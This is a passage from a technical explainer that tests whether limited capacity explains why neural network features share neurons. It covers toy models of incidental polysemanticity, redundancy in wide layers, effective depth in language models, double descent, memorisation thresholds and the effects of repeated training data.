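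For a language model, there may be so many features that no width we can train reaches the threshold. We would then see only the declining part of the curve, where the explanations make similar predictions, so a width sweep alone could not identify the cause.

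## Compressed structure in networks with room to spare

A width sweep of a language model may never reach the point where neurons stop being scarce, but a toy model can start beyond it. If neurons still share features when there are more than enough of them, the capacity explanation seems to fail immediately. That conclusion follows only under three conditions:

- Someone has measured a surplus of the same resource that the explanation calls scarce.
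- The same features still share neurons despite the surplus.
- A network of the same size has a solution without the sharing, at equal or lower loss.

Without the last condition, the sharing might help the network in some way that extra neurons wouldn't change.

### Chance collisions with a neuron for every feature

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, built a toy model that meets all three conditions. It has n features and m neurons, with m at least as large as n, and it computes ReLU(WWᵀx) without biases. Row i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at full strength, so the loss is

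Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

The first two terms, for reconstruction and interference, correspond to those in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The third is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the activations.

The network can reconstruct its inputs perfectly either by giving each feature its own neuron or by putting two features on one neuron with opposite signs, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. The L1 penalty is also the same, so the two solutions have equal loss, and the random initial weights determine which one the network learns.

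Each feature's direction starts out spread over all m neurons. The reconstruction term increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate. If we ignore overlaps, a weight grows only if its absolute value is above

θ = λ / (4(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²))

With λ = 0.01 and ‖Wᵢ‖² = 0.95, for example, weights above 0.05 grow and smaller ones shrink. As the small weights disappear, ‖Wᵢ‖² gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises, until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

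Two features have their largest initial weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the weights have the same sign, the directions overlap positively and training pushes at least one feature off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU removes the interference and nothing separates the features. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is

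n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, this gives:

| Neurons | Expected shared neurons | Features that share | Neurons with no feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 50% | 64 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 6% | 1,800 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% | 3,844 |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.8% | 16,129 |

The constant of ¼ needs checking, because the formula counts pairs of features and several pairs can start on one neuron. With 256 neurons, only about 40 should initially attract features of both signs. But only one feature of each sign can stay on a neuron, and the others move elsewhere, which creates new pairs. Each neuron therefore has two places, and the 256 features end up in 256 of the 512 places. If the places are filled at random, both places on a given neuron are full with probability ½ × 255/511, which gives 63.9 shared neurons. The same calculation for 2,048 neurons gives 8.0. When Lecomte and colleagues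 trained the model with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons, they also found ¼ fairly accurate.

These rules predict less sharing than the earlier example with 100 features, where any number of features could settle on one neuron. With at most two per neuron, the expected shortfall at 200 neurons is about 12 instead of 21. So we can't predict the shortfall without knowing which collisions training resolves.

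The toy model is a counterexample to the claim that neurons become polysemantic only when there are too few of them. A defender of the capacity explanation might reply that the network could effectively use only 192 of its 256 neurons, since 64 stayed empty. Training it on 512 features would test this, because the best solution then puts two features on every neuron. If training fills all 256 neurons, the 64 that stayed empty before were usable too.

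However, chance collisions cause little sharing when neurons greatly outnumber features. With eight neurons per feature, only 16 of the 256 features share neurons, so collisions could not explain a layer of that width in which most features share. The toy model also never has more features than neurons, so it cannot meet the stronger criterion of Shi and colleagues, which requires more recoverable features than dimensions.

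### Objections to the toy model

A reader commented under *Incidental polysemanticity* that the result probably depends on each training input containing only one feature. The reader expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, perhaps to zero after enough training, if features were active independently and often enough to occur together. Lecomte replied that the assumption is fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should measure the effect.

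A rough calculation suggests that the timing of interference between features matters. Suppose two features share a neuron and each is on with probability p, so the expected error is 2p², as in the earlier example. Moving one feature a small distance ε onto an empty neuron reduces this error only in proportion to ε², but increases the L1 penalty in proportion to ε. For small ε, the added penalty is larger than the reduction in error. Gradient descent would therefore leave an established pair where it is, even though separating the two features completely would lower the loss.

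The reader's prediction is more plausible for pairs that are still forming, because their directions are spread over many neurons and any negative overlap between features that occur together increases the loss from the start. Testing this would require varying p from the beginning of training. The closest evidence is the mixed neurons that Jermyn and colleagues found. The inputs to those networks did contain several features at once, but the networks were also short of input dimensions.

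The same reader asked why the L1 penalty was necessary, given that a pair with opposite signs doesn't increase the loss without it. Lecomte answered that without the penalty we could rotate the hidden layer freely, so asking what a single neuron represents would mean little. That is a good reason to include the penalty, but it limits what we can infer from the model about ordinary networks, where L1 penalties are uncommon. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for similar dynamics caused by activation functions or normalisation.

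The abstract of the 2024 paper by Lecomte and others lists noise as a cause alongside regularisation. Shi and colleagues say the paper establishes the mechanism in simplified settings and also observes it in trained models. That observation makes it more likely that collisions happen outside the toy model, but doesn't show how common they are. The original post leaves open whether most polysemanticity in real networks arises this way.

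*Incidental polysemanticity* also proposes a remedy that could help identify collisions. The remedy is to duplicate a mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. If the features had merely collided, each copy might take over one of them. But duplication adds a neuron, so success would also be consistent with a shortage of neurons. Overwriting an unused neuron with the second copy would be more informative because it keeps the network the same size.

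### Wide layers that fill with copies

Spare neurons can also become copies of one another. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with wide final hidden layers. They then switched off all but a random subset of the neurons in that layer, without retraining.

| Task | Neurons in the layer | Random neurons needed to fit the training set |
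|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | about 50 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 512 | about 100 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,024 | about 200 |

A linear map from a subset of this size could also reproduce the whole layer's activations almost perfectly, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. The layers therefore behaved like five to ten copies of the same representation, each with its own noise. Averaging independent copies should divide the noise by the square root of their number. The gap between the test error and that of a large ensemble shrank at this rate, halving when the number of neurons quadrupled.

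A shortage of neurons cannot explain these copies, but a surplus was not enough to produce them. The copies also required a regulariser and enough training. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the errors remained correlated and the layer did not split into independent copies. Stopping training too early also prevented the copies from forming fully. In one run, the full network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data, and random subsets of 128 and 256 neurons reached it over roughly the next 20.

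In the toy model of Lecomte and colleagues, the L1 penalty moved each feature onto a single neuron and left other neurons empty, whereas in these classifiers the extra neurons carried copies when training included weight decay. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the regularisers alone, but they show that having spare neurons doesn't determine how a network uses them.

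The width of the earlier layers also mattered. Doimo and colleagues found redundancy when they fixed the width of the final layer and widened the layers before it. When they widened only the final layer of a network too narrow to fit its training images, the test error did not fall and the layer did not become redundant.

They found no copies in a network with 8,192 final neurons trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They concluded that the layer was too narrow to represent all the relevant features redundantly. That is plausible, but the network still misclassified about 8% of its training images. Since copies had appeared only in networks with no training error, longer training might have produced them at the same width.

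Switching off neurons is a useful way to measure how many are surplus because it requires no list of features, but it doesn't show whether the remaining neurons are monosemantic. A layer could hold several copies of the same information, each made up of neurons that mix features, and so be both redundant and polysemantic. A shortage of neurons in that layer would then be an unlikely cause of the mixing.

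### Layers that later layers hardly build on

A language model may also have more layers than it uses well. In a transformer, each layer reads a vector called the residual stream and adds its output to it, so later layers can build on earlier results. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined how much later layers do this in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mostly using ten school maths problems.

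In Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model Csordás and colleagues studied in detail, layers from about the middle onwards changed the stream much less than earlier layers did, except for the last few. They also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had a small effect on later layers and almost none on the processing of later tokens, but it affected the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The late layers therefore refined the prediction, mostly without building on each other's results.

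"Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?" tests what deeper models do with their extra layers by training linear maps from the layers of a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to those of one with 14 billion. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. The paper also found that models did not use their later layers more for harder maths problems or for questions with more reasoning steps.

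Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, followed this up with Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They found that the effective share of the layers was roughly constant across model sizes and tasks, and that training on long chains of reasoning did not increase it. However, their three measures disagree about how large the surplus is. For the 32-billion-parameter base model, which has 64 layers, they give the following results on school maths problems:

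| Where the effective part ends | Layers left over |
|---|---|
| Layer outputs begin to reinforce the stream instead of cancelling parts of it | 17 |
| The divergence between the intermediate and final predictions drops below half its maximum | 6 |
| The top five tokens of the intermediate and final predictions overlap by more than 0.3 | 4 |

On the same problems, one of the smaller models had an effective share of 7% by the second measure and 86% by the third. Hu and colleagues say their measures are somewhat unstable, especially the two based on intermediate predictions. The shift between early and late layers is well supported, but the number of spare layers remains uncertain.

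There is better evidence that architecture and training affect how a model uses its depth. *Mix-LN* (2024) compared small language models that normalised the stream at different points. It found that with normalisation before each layer (Pre-LN), which is standard in current models, the deep layers became very similar to each other. Removing most layers after the first hardly affected performance. With normalisation after each layer (Post-LN), the early layers were similar instead.

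One proposed reason is that the residual stream grows as Pre-LN layers add to it, so each new output changes it less. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found in controlled experiments that the stream's variance increased with depth and that deeper models used their layers less well. Later layers could compensate by learning larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this.

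We can also change the training without changing the final architecture. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models which gained layers during training used their depth more than ordinary models, at both 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. This supports an optimisation explanation more directly than the normalisation results, which involve changing the architecture. The training objective may also matter. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models on maths problems, those that did not have to predict the question used more of their layers on the answer. This is weak evidence, because they examined only four examples.

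Very deep models provide a clearer sign of a training failure. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), the loss of Pre-LN models stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512, although the 512-layer result came from a single seed. A 512-layer model can reproduce a 256-layer model of the same width if its extra layers add zero to the residual stream, so a higher training loss would mean that training had missed a better solution. But the reported loss is on new data, so overfitting could also contribute.

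The LayerRoPE design reached a lower loss than the alternatives at every depth, even with the learning rate tuned for each method. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) also found that a modified Post-LN design outperformed Pre-LN from 64 to 1,024 layers. These results show that the same number of layers can be more useful in another architecture, but not that a Pre-LN model could have reached the same loss.

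### A surplus of one resource and a shortage of another

A network with spare layers can still have too few dimensions, and the two may even tend to occur together. Csordás and colleagues argue that if late layers work independently, all the information they need must be in the residual stream at the same time. The width of the stream could therefore be an important bottleneck. A model might have 17 layers to spare and still mix features because its stream is too narrow.

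Other resources can come apart in the same way:

| Surplus | Possible shortage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Input dimensions | Jermyn and colleagues used 1,024 neurons for 512 features, but compressed the features into 64 dimensions |
| Neurons in the final layer | Size of the earlier layers | Doimo and colleagues widened the final layer of a narrow network without improving it |
| Dimensions | Weight norm | In the earlier example with 1,000 features, strong weight decay left 65 of 100 dimensions empty |
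| Neurons | Bits | A network that can store 2.4 million bits cannot store 11.5 million, even if some neurons are idle |

Spare capacity therefore rules out a capacity explanation only if both concern the same resource. The spare capacity must also be effective capacity, measured under the training procedure in question.

Tracking the same features from the narrow network to the wide one also matters. Suppose a layer with 50 neurons represents 100 features and a layer with 200 neurons represents 400. The wider layer is as short of neurons as the narrower one because it has learned 300 more features, and both average two features per neuron. If the original 100 features now have their own neurons and only the new ones share, the result fits the capacity explanation, even though the average hasn't changed.

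The alternative solution can come from another training run, or we can build it by hand, since it only has to show that the network had enough of the resource. We should compare its loss with the trained network's, both with and without the regularisation penalty. If the solution without sharing is at least as good on both, neither a shortage of the named resource nor the penalty on the weights explains the sharing. If it has a lower prediction error but a higher total loss because it needs larger weights, the network had enough neurons but the penalty favoured sharing them. Reducing the weight decay could then remove the sharing, while adding neurons might not.

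## Changing the amount of data: the interpolation threshold and double descent

We can also test for a capacity shortage by keeping the network fixed and adding training examples until it can no longer store them all. If limited capacity determines what a network represents, its internal structure should change at the dataset size where this happens. That size should be larger for a larger network, and smaller under a regulariser that reduces how much the network can store.

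If storage capacity causes the change, we can calculate the dataset size at which it should occur. One of the networks that Morris and colleagues trained had about 670,000 parameters and could store about 2.6 million bits, enough for 3,700 random strings of 704 bits. Its structure should change near 3,700 strings, and a network with twice the capacity should change near 7,400. If both change at the same dataset size, storage capacity doesn't set the transition.

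### Double descent

The interpolation threshold is the point where training can only just fit every example, and test error often peaks there. As a network grows, its test error falls, rises towards the threshold and then falls again. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) credits Belkin and colleagues with naming this pattern double descent in 2019, though others had noticed it earlier.

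Later that year, Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent when they varied network size, training length or the number of examples. They proposed one explanation for all three, using effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit. Test error peaks when this number is close to the number of training examples. A larger network or longer training moves the procedure past this threshold, while more data can move it back. On a translation task, transformers of some sizes did worse with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000, because the larger dataset had brought them to the threshold.

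Linear regression shows where such a peak can come from. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, analyse a model with p coefficients β, fitted to n examples whose labels contain noise of variance σ². If several sets of coefficients fit equally well, the procedure chooses the smallest. For given training inputs, the expected error on new examples is

‖(I − Π)β‖² + σ² Σⱼ 1/sⱼ²

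Π projects onto the directions that the training inputs cover, so the first term is the signal that the model misses. The sⱼ are the nonzero singular values of the training inputs, which measure how much the inputs vary in each direction. Where they hardly vary, fitting the noise requires a very large coefficient, which then causes large errors on new inputs. Some of the sⱼ are very small when n is close to p. With 128 coefficients, a signal of length 1 and σ = 0.3, the averages over random inputs are:

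| Examples | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 96 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 120 | 0.06 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| 140 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 256 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The error triples when the number of examples rises from 96 to 120. Without label noise, the second term disappears and so does the peak. A peak in test error therefore requires both a match between the number of examples and the number of parameters, and something that the model can fit but that doesn't carry over to new inputs.

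### From data points to features

We can't tell from a peak in test error what happens inside the network. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* by training the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on limited data. Their inputs had 10,000 equally important features, each zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. They rescaled every input to length 1. The network compressed each input into two dimensions, h = Wx, and reconstructed it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

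Elhage and colleagues had trained on unlimited fresh inputs, but Henighan and colleagues drew a fixed set of T inputs and used all of them at each of 50,000 steps. This let them change the amount of data without changing the number of steps.

With few examples, the feature directions are scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors h of the training examples form a regular polygon with T corners. The network treats each example as if it were a feature. With many examples, five of the 10,000 features form a pentagon, and the network largely ignores the other 9,995. Henighan and colleagues call the first kind "data-point features" and the second "generalising features", because only the second is useful for new inputs.

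To follow the change, they applied the formula for the capacity Cᵢ to both the hidden vectors and the feature directions. On small datasets, each example has a capacity of 2/T, as expected for the corners of a regular polygon. On large datasets, the five pentagon features have high capacities, though notably below the expected 2/5, because small overlaps with thousands of other features add up to a significant part of the denominator.

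Between these two regimes, the structure is messy and the test loss, averaged over four random datasets of each size, has a clear peak. The effect isn't limited to two hidden dimensions. Varying T and the number of hidden dimensions together revealed regions where a larger network or more data made the test loss worse. The labels contain no noise, since the target is the input itself, but the paper suggests that the unavoidable error from compressing 10,000 features so heavily plays the same role as noise.

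The network had only two dimensions at every dataset size, which was always too few, so it always used superposition. The amount of data changed what it represented in those dimensions. The shortage of dimensions can therefore explain why the network used superposition, but not what it represented that way.

### How two dimensions can store many examples

It may seem odd that two dimensions can hold a hundred separate examples. The examples are almost perpendicular to begin with. Each has about ten active features out of 10,000, so two of them share 0.01 features on average. Suppose they share none, and place their hidden vectors evenly around a circle of radius r. For a stored example, the readout along its own direction is r², and along its nearest neighbour's it is r² cos(2π/T). A bias of −r² cos(2π/T) removes the neighbours, and the example comes back at full strength if

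r² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/T))

For ten examples, r² is 5.2, and for a hundred it is 507. The squared weights sum to T × r², or about 52 and 51,000, so storing ten times as many examples takes nearly a thousand times as much squared weight. With unlimited precision, the network could store any number of examples this way. But weight decay penalises large weights, so it could limit how many examples the network stores.

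### The replications

Henighan and colleagues published replications by two outside researchers alongside their results. Adam Jermyn, who had worked on the monosemantic toy networks described earlier, repeated the two-dimensional experiment. He found the same three regimes and similar geometry, but quite different numbers:

| | Original | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Examples at which the polygons break down | about 700 | about 100 |
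| Examples at which generalising features appear | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

The inputs have length 1, so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. At the peak, the original networks had a slightly higher loss than this, and Jermyn's had a loss thousands of times higher. He checked that his numbers were stable across runs but could not find the reason for the difference. Henighan and colleagues suspect an unidentified difference in training settings. There is therefore good evidence that the transitions exist, but their locations are uncertain by a factor of four to seven, even in a toy model with a published recipe.

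The other replicator, Marius Hobbhahn, used a tenth as many features and made each more frequent. He found double descent with similar geometry, and found it again with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 1,000 features, each active on 1% of inputs, and only 3,000 training steps. The test loss peaked at 1.53 with 500 examples and fell to 0.993 with 40,000. But from about 1,900 examples onwards, the networks did slightly worse than always guessing the average training input. The second descent in their experiment shows the network recovering from harmful memorisation, with no sign that it learned useful features.

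Test loss is a poor measure of feature learning in this model. Each of 1,000 features contributes about 0.001 to the squared length of an input, so reconstructing five features perfectly would lower the loss by only about 0.005, or 0.0005 with 10,000 features. The pentagon is visible in the weights but would barely affect the loss, so a threshold test has to measure the structure directly.

### Does storage or feature frequency set the transition?

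Jermyn also tested what determines the dataset size at which generalising features appear. The original researchers had suggested two explanations. At that size, the network may no longer be able to store the examples separately, for instance because weight decay limits its weights. Or each feature may have occurred in enough different combinations for the network to tell it apart from the features that happened to accompany it.

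If storage determines where the transition occurs, stronger weight decay should move it to smaller datasets. Jermyn trained networks with different weight decays, and the jump in the features' capacities stayed at the same dataset size.

If frequency sets the transition, the transition should depend on how many times an average feature occurs in the dataset, which is T multiplied by the probability that a feature is active. Jermyn varied that probability widely, and the jump always came when each feature had occurred roughly ten times. For features that are active once in 1,000 inputs, this means about 10,000 examples, which is between the 5,000 in the original experiment and the 20,000 in his replication.

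This is one of the few published tests in which the capacity and data explanations predicted different results in advance, and the data explanation did better. Overlap between examples is a possible confound, because more frequent features increase it and overlapping examples are harder to store separately. But the number of other examples that share a feature with a given one grows as T times the square of the feature's frequency. If overlap ended memorisation, making features ten times as frequent should cut the dataset size at the transition a hundredfold. Jermyn's rule implies a tenfold cut, so the way his curves line up favours frequency over overlap as the explanation.

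The weight decay result is less decisive. If weight decay is treated as a penalty on squared weights, and the total squared weight needed grows as T³, then a tenfold increase in weight decay should roughly halve the number of examples worth storing. The effect is smaller if the decay also applies to the biases. Detecting it would require a wide range of weight decays and closely spaced dataset sizes.

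More importantly, Jermyn reports that the curves for different frequencies line up less well in networks with more hidden dimensions. The capacities of the best-represented features also keep falling as the dataset grows beyond the transition, which neither hypothesis explains. The rule of ten occurrences is therefore well supported for networks with two hidden dimensions but less reliable for those with more.

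### Dataset size in bits

Morris and colleagues report that double descent begins exactly where the dataset's information content exceeds the network's capacity, which seems to favour storage. They estimated capacity from random strings and plotted test loss against the ratio of information content to capacity, both in bits. Test loss rose as the ratio approached 1 and fell rapidly once the ratio passed 1.

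They found this with random strings and with web text, which they carefully deduplicated and cut into 64-token sequences. They used a reference model to measure the text's information content, because this depends on how well a good model can already predict the text. For example, if text contains four bits per token, a sequence contains 256 bits. A network with 6.9 million parameters and a capacity of 25 million bits should then reach its limit at about 98,000 sequences. This agrees with their observation that test loss on text began to fall at around 100,000 sequences, depending on the network's size.

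The agreement between the two kinds of data is good evidence that storage determines where the peak occurs, but weaker evidence about what networks learn after it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads to generalisation. They present this as one theory, and they measured losses and stored bits, not the change in structure that it implies. The theory also cannot explain the result with random strings, which have no shared patterns. A network can do no better on new random strings than give every token the same probability. The second descent on random strings must therefore come from wrong predictions becoming less confident, much as the toy networks of Sun and colleagues return to a constant guess.

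### Two transitions

The results of Jermyn and of Morris and colleagues need not conflict, because they concern different transitions. In the toy model, the polygons break down and the test loss jumps at one dataset size, and the generalising features appear at a much larger one. Morris and colleagues located the first change, and Jermyn tested the second. Storage could determine when memorisation fails, and feature frequency could determine when the network can learn features instead. Jermyn's null result doesn't rule out that weight decay affects the breakdown of the polygons.

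Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, measured both limits in one task. They trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs. To measure memorisation capacity, they gave every pair a random answer and counted how many of these answers a network could learn. To find the dataset size needed for generalisation, they trained on part of the correct table and tested on the rest.

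Larger networks could memorise more pairs and needed less data to generalise. A network of width 64 learned the general rule from about 3,000 pairs, and one of width 32 needed about 4,000. A network's memorisation capacity can therefore be above or below the amount of data it needs to generalise, and which is larger affects whether a peak appears. With 2,600 training pairs, networks with widths between 24 and 40 memorised the training set and got almost nothing right on new pairs, although some smaller networks did better. With 4,000 or 5,000 pairs, accuracy on new pairs rose steadily with width and there was no double descent.

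Huang and colleagues then made the rule harder to learn by squaring the sum. They predicted that this would raise the amount of data needed for generalisation without affecting memorisation. With 3,000 pairs, double descent became much more pronounced, as predicted. This result supports their account, though only on arithmetic tasks.

These results also complicate the frequency explanation, because networks of different widths needed different amounts of data. If only a fixed number of occurrences mattered, they should have needed the same amount. In this task, then, size affects both transitions. Why some networks generalise only long after memorising the training set is a question about training time.

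### Structure at the peak in an image classifier

In larger networks, we cannot plot the hidden vectors and look for polygons. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) instead measured the dimension of the set of activation vectors that images of the same class produce. This dimension is roughly the number of directions that matter for separating the set from the other classes. They trained image classifiers of different widths with 10% of the labels randomised and no regularisation.

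At the end of training, this dimension fell, rose and fell again as the networks got wider, as did the test error. The size of the sets and the correlations between their centres changed steadily with width. The peak in test error is therefore correlated with a change in internal structure, but Stephenson and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

They also found that memorisation happens mostly in the later layers. In a network that had memorised random labels, they reset the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training. The network recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it would have reached if training had stopped at the best time. A threshold test on a deep network should therefore measure each layer separately, because an average over all layers could hide a large change in a few of them.

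### Repeated examples

Even when a dataset is far too large to memorise, a network can memorise a small part of it that is repeated often enough. Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000 in the toy model. The network learned a separate direction for that example alongside four generalising features, and the example took up the room that a fifth feature would otherwise have occupied. Two or three repeats did not have this effect.

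Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, found something similar in language models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% were unique and 10% came from a smaller pool of repeated text. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times raised the loss of a model with 800 million parameters almost to that of a model with 340 million. Repeating a large pool a few times or a tiny pool many times did much less harm.

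The most damaging range of repeats depended on model size. With 1,220 repeats, the damage was greatest for models with 10 to 100 million parameters, and with 122 repeats it was greatest at around one billion. The damage also peaked where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this range the model can memorise the repeated text, but only by using a large share of its capacity.

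Repeated data harmed some abilities more than others. To test copying, they gave models a paragraph of a novel 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, the most harmful number of repeats reduced copying to the level of a model up to three times smaller, while general test loss rose only to that of a model at most 15% smaller. They also examined induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. A score for how well a model's heads find these earlier occurrences fell, on average, to the level of a model 32% smaller. With higher shares of repeated text, copying still fell disproportionately, but this score did not.

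This is good evidence that repeated text damages a particular mechanism, but it doesn't show that limited capacity caused the damage.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with training data proportional to model size. They again used 10% repeated tokens, and the loss peaked at an intermediate repeat count, 1% to 4% above the loss without repetition. The loss was highest at about 1,400 repeats for a model with 34 million parameters and 155 for one with 344 million. They estimate that the larger model did only as well as one trained without repetition on 67% of the compute. They based this estimate on six runs and treat the exact figure with caution.

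Their numbers allow a rough check of the capacity interpretation:

| Parameters | Worst pool of repeated text | Bits in the pool, at 4 per token | Capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 50,000 tokens | 0.2 million | 122 million | 0.2% |
| 344 million | 4.5 million tokens | 18 million | 1,240 million | 1.5% |

In the experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, the share would be about 14%. None of these pools comes close to filling the network. Effective capacity may be much lower in models that see the text only 155 times, but it would have to be dozens or hundreds of times lower for these pools to fill it. The share also rises with model size, because the worst pool grew as the 1.84th power of the parameter count, whereas measured storage grows roughly in proportion to it.

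Chudnovsky and colleagues also varied training length by up to a factor of 16 at a given model size, and the worst repeat count changed little. Since repeats always made up 10% of the tokens, the worst pool must have grown roughly in proportion to training length. A fixed storage limit would have kept the pool the same size and changed the repeat count.

So repeated text probably doesn't harm the model by filling up its total storage. It might still compete for something scarcer, such as the few attention heads that copy text, or the cause may be statistical. Chudnovsky and colleagues obtained a similar peak from linear regression in which the labels depend partly on inputs the model isn't given. The part of a label that comes from these inputs is the same every time the example is repeated, so repetition gives it extra weight instead of averaging it out. This model has no attention heads,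 so the peak in the loss is not in itself evidence that induction heads were damaged.

### When there is no peak

Double descent will probably not appear in an ordinary, well-tuned training run. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that regularisation and early stopping normally remove the peak, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

The regression example shows why. A small penalty λ on the squared coefficients changes the fitted noise from σ² Σ 1/sⱼ² to

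σ² Σⱼ sⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ)²

Without the penalty, a direction with sⱼ² = 0.01 multiplies the noise variance by 100; with λ = 1, the factor is 0.01. With the penalty, no direction can contribute more than σ²/(4λ) to the variance, so a suitable penalty flattens the peak without changing the number of examples at which n equals p.

A missing peak is weak evidence against a capacity limit. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the smallest networks could not memorise 4,000 pairs and the largest could, so the series crossed the memorisation limit without a peak. Finding a peak isn't conclusive either, because the regression peak depends on noise as well as size.

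Using parameter count as the horizontal axis is another problem. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite Curth and colleagues, who argue that it may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models. Even the regression model, which always has 128 coefficients, illustrates this, because their expected squared length is 2.5 with 120 examples and 1.1 with 256. A model with a fixed number of parameters can learn a more or less extreme function depending on the data, so a threshold expressed in parameters needn't apply to another architecture or training procedure. Plotting the results against measured capacity, as Morris and colleagues did, is better, provided that capacity is measured under the same training procedure.

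### What the threshold test can decide

To use the threshold as a test, we should vary the dataset size in small steps at three or more network sizes and several strengths of weight decay, with the number of training steps fixed. At each setting, we record when individual examples lose their own structure and when shared features gain theirs. The two candidate causes then make different predictions:

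| Change | Storage sets the transition | Feature frequency sets the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the measured capacity | Needs twice as many examples | Does not move |
| Stronger weight decay | Needs fewer examples | Does not move |
| Features twice as frequent | Moves little, unless examples begin to overlap | Needs half as many examples |

We should apply the table to each transition separately, because storage may determine one and frequency the other. If neither column fits, size affects learning in some way other than through storage. This was the case for the networks of Huang and colleagues, which needed less data when they were larger.

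Even a clear result in favour of storage would explain only why a network represents examples instead of features, not why features share neurons in a network trained on plenty of data. The toy model used superposition on both sides of the transition.

Most large language models are far beyond the storage threshold, meaning that their training data contains much more information than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits. Even at two bits per token, the text contains about 30 trillion bits, roughly a thousand times as much. Rare features may still have too few examples. A feature that occurs once in every trillion tokens would appear only 15 times in the whole run, close to the number at which features began to form in Jermyn's toy networks.

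## Changing the statistics of the data

We can also change what the examples contain while keeping their number, the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training fixed. We change only how often features occur, how they correlate or whether particular examples are present. If a shortage of dimensions fully explains a structure, changing which features occur together should have little effect on it, because the same number of features still has to fit and it doesn't matter which ones share dimensions. If the structure comes from the data, the arrangement of features should change to match the new correlations.

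In one case, researchers found a structure that depended on network size, and later discovered that it came from a small group of images.

### Blocks of similar layers

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained image classifiers of many widths and depths and compared every pair of layers within each network. They used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers represent the same set of images on a scale from 0 to 1. As the networks got wider or deeper, a block appeared, a long run of layers that were nearly identical by this measure. The block appeared with every random seed, but its size and position varied.

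Nguyen and colleagues tested whether blocks of similar layers depend on a network's absolute size or on its size relative to the training set. They kept the architecture fixed and trained on fewer images, and blocks then appeared in narrower networks too. The researchers concluded that blocks arise when a network's capacity is large relative to its training data, which attributes them to excess capacity rather than limited capacity. The dataset comparison supports this conclusion better than the width comparison does, because widening a network without a correction such as μP also changes how it trains. But the dataset comparison doesn't show what the similar layers were representing.

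The formula for CKA offers a clue. Each layer's activations have principal components, the directions along which they vary most. If λᵢ is the variance of component i in one layer, and uᵢ lists the images' positions along it, scaled to length 1, then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ λ′ⱼ²)

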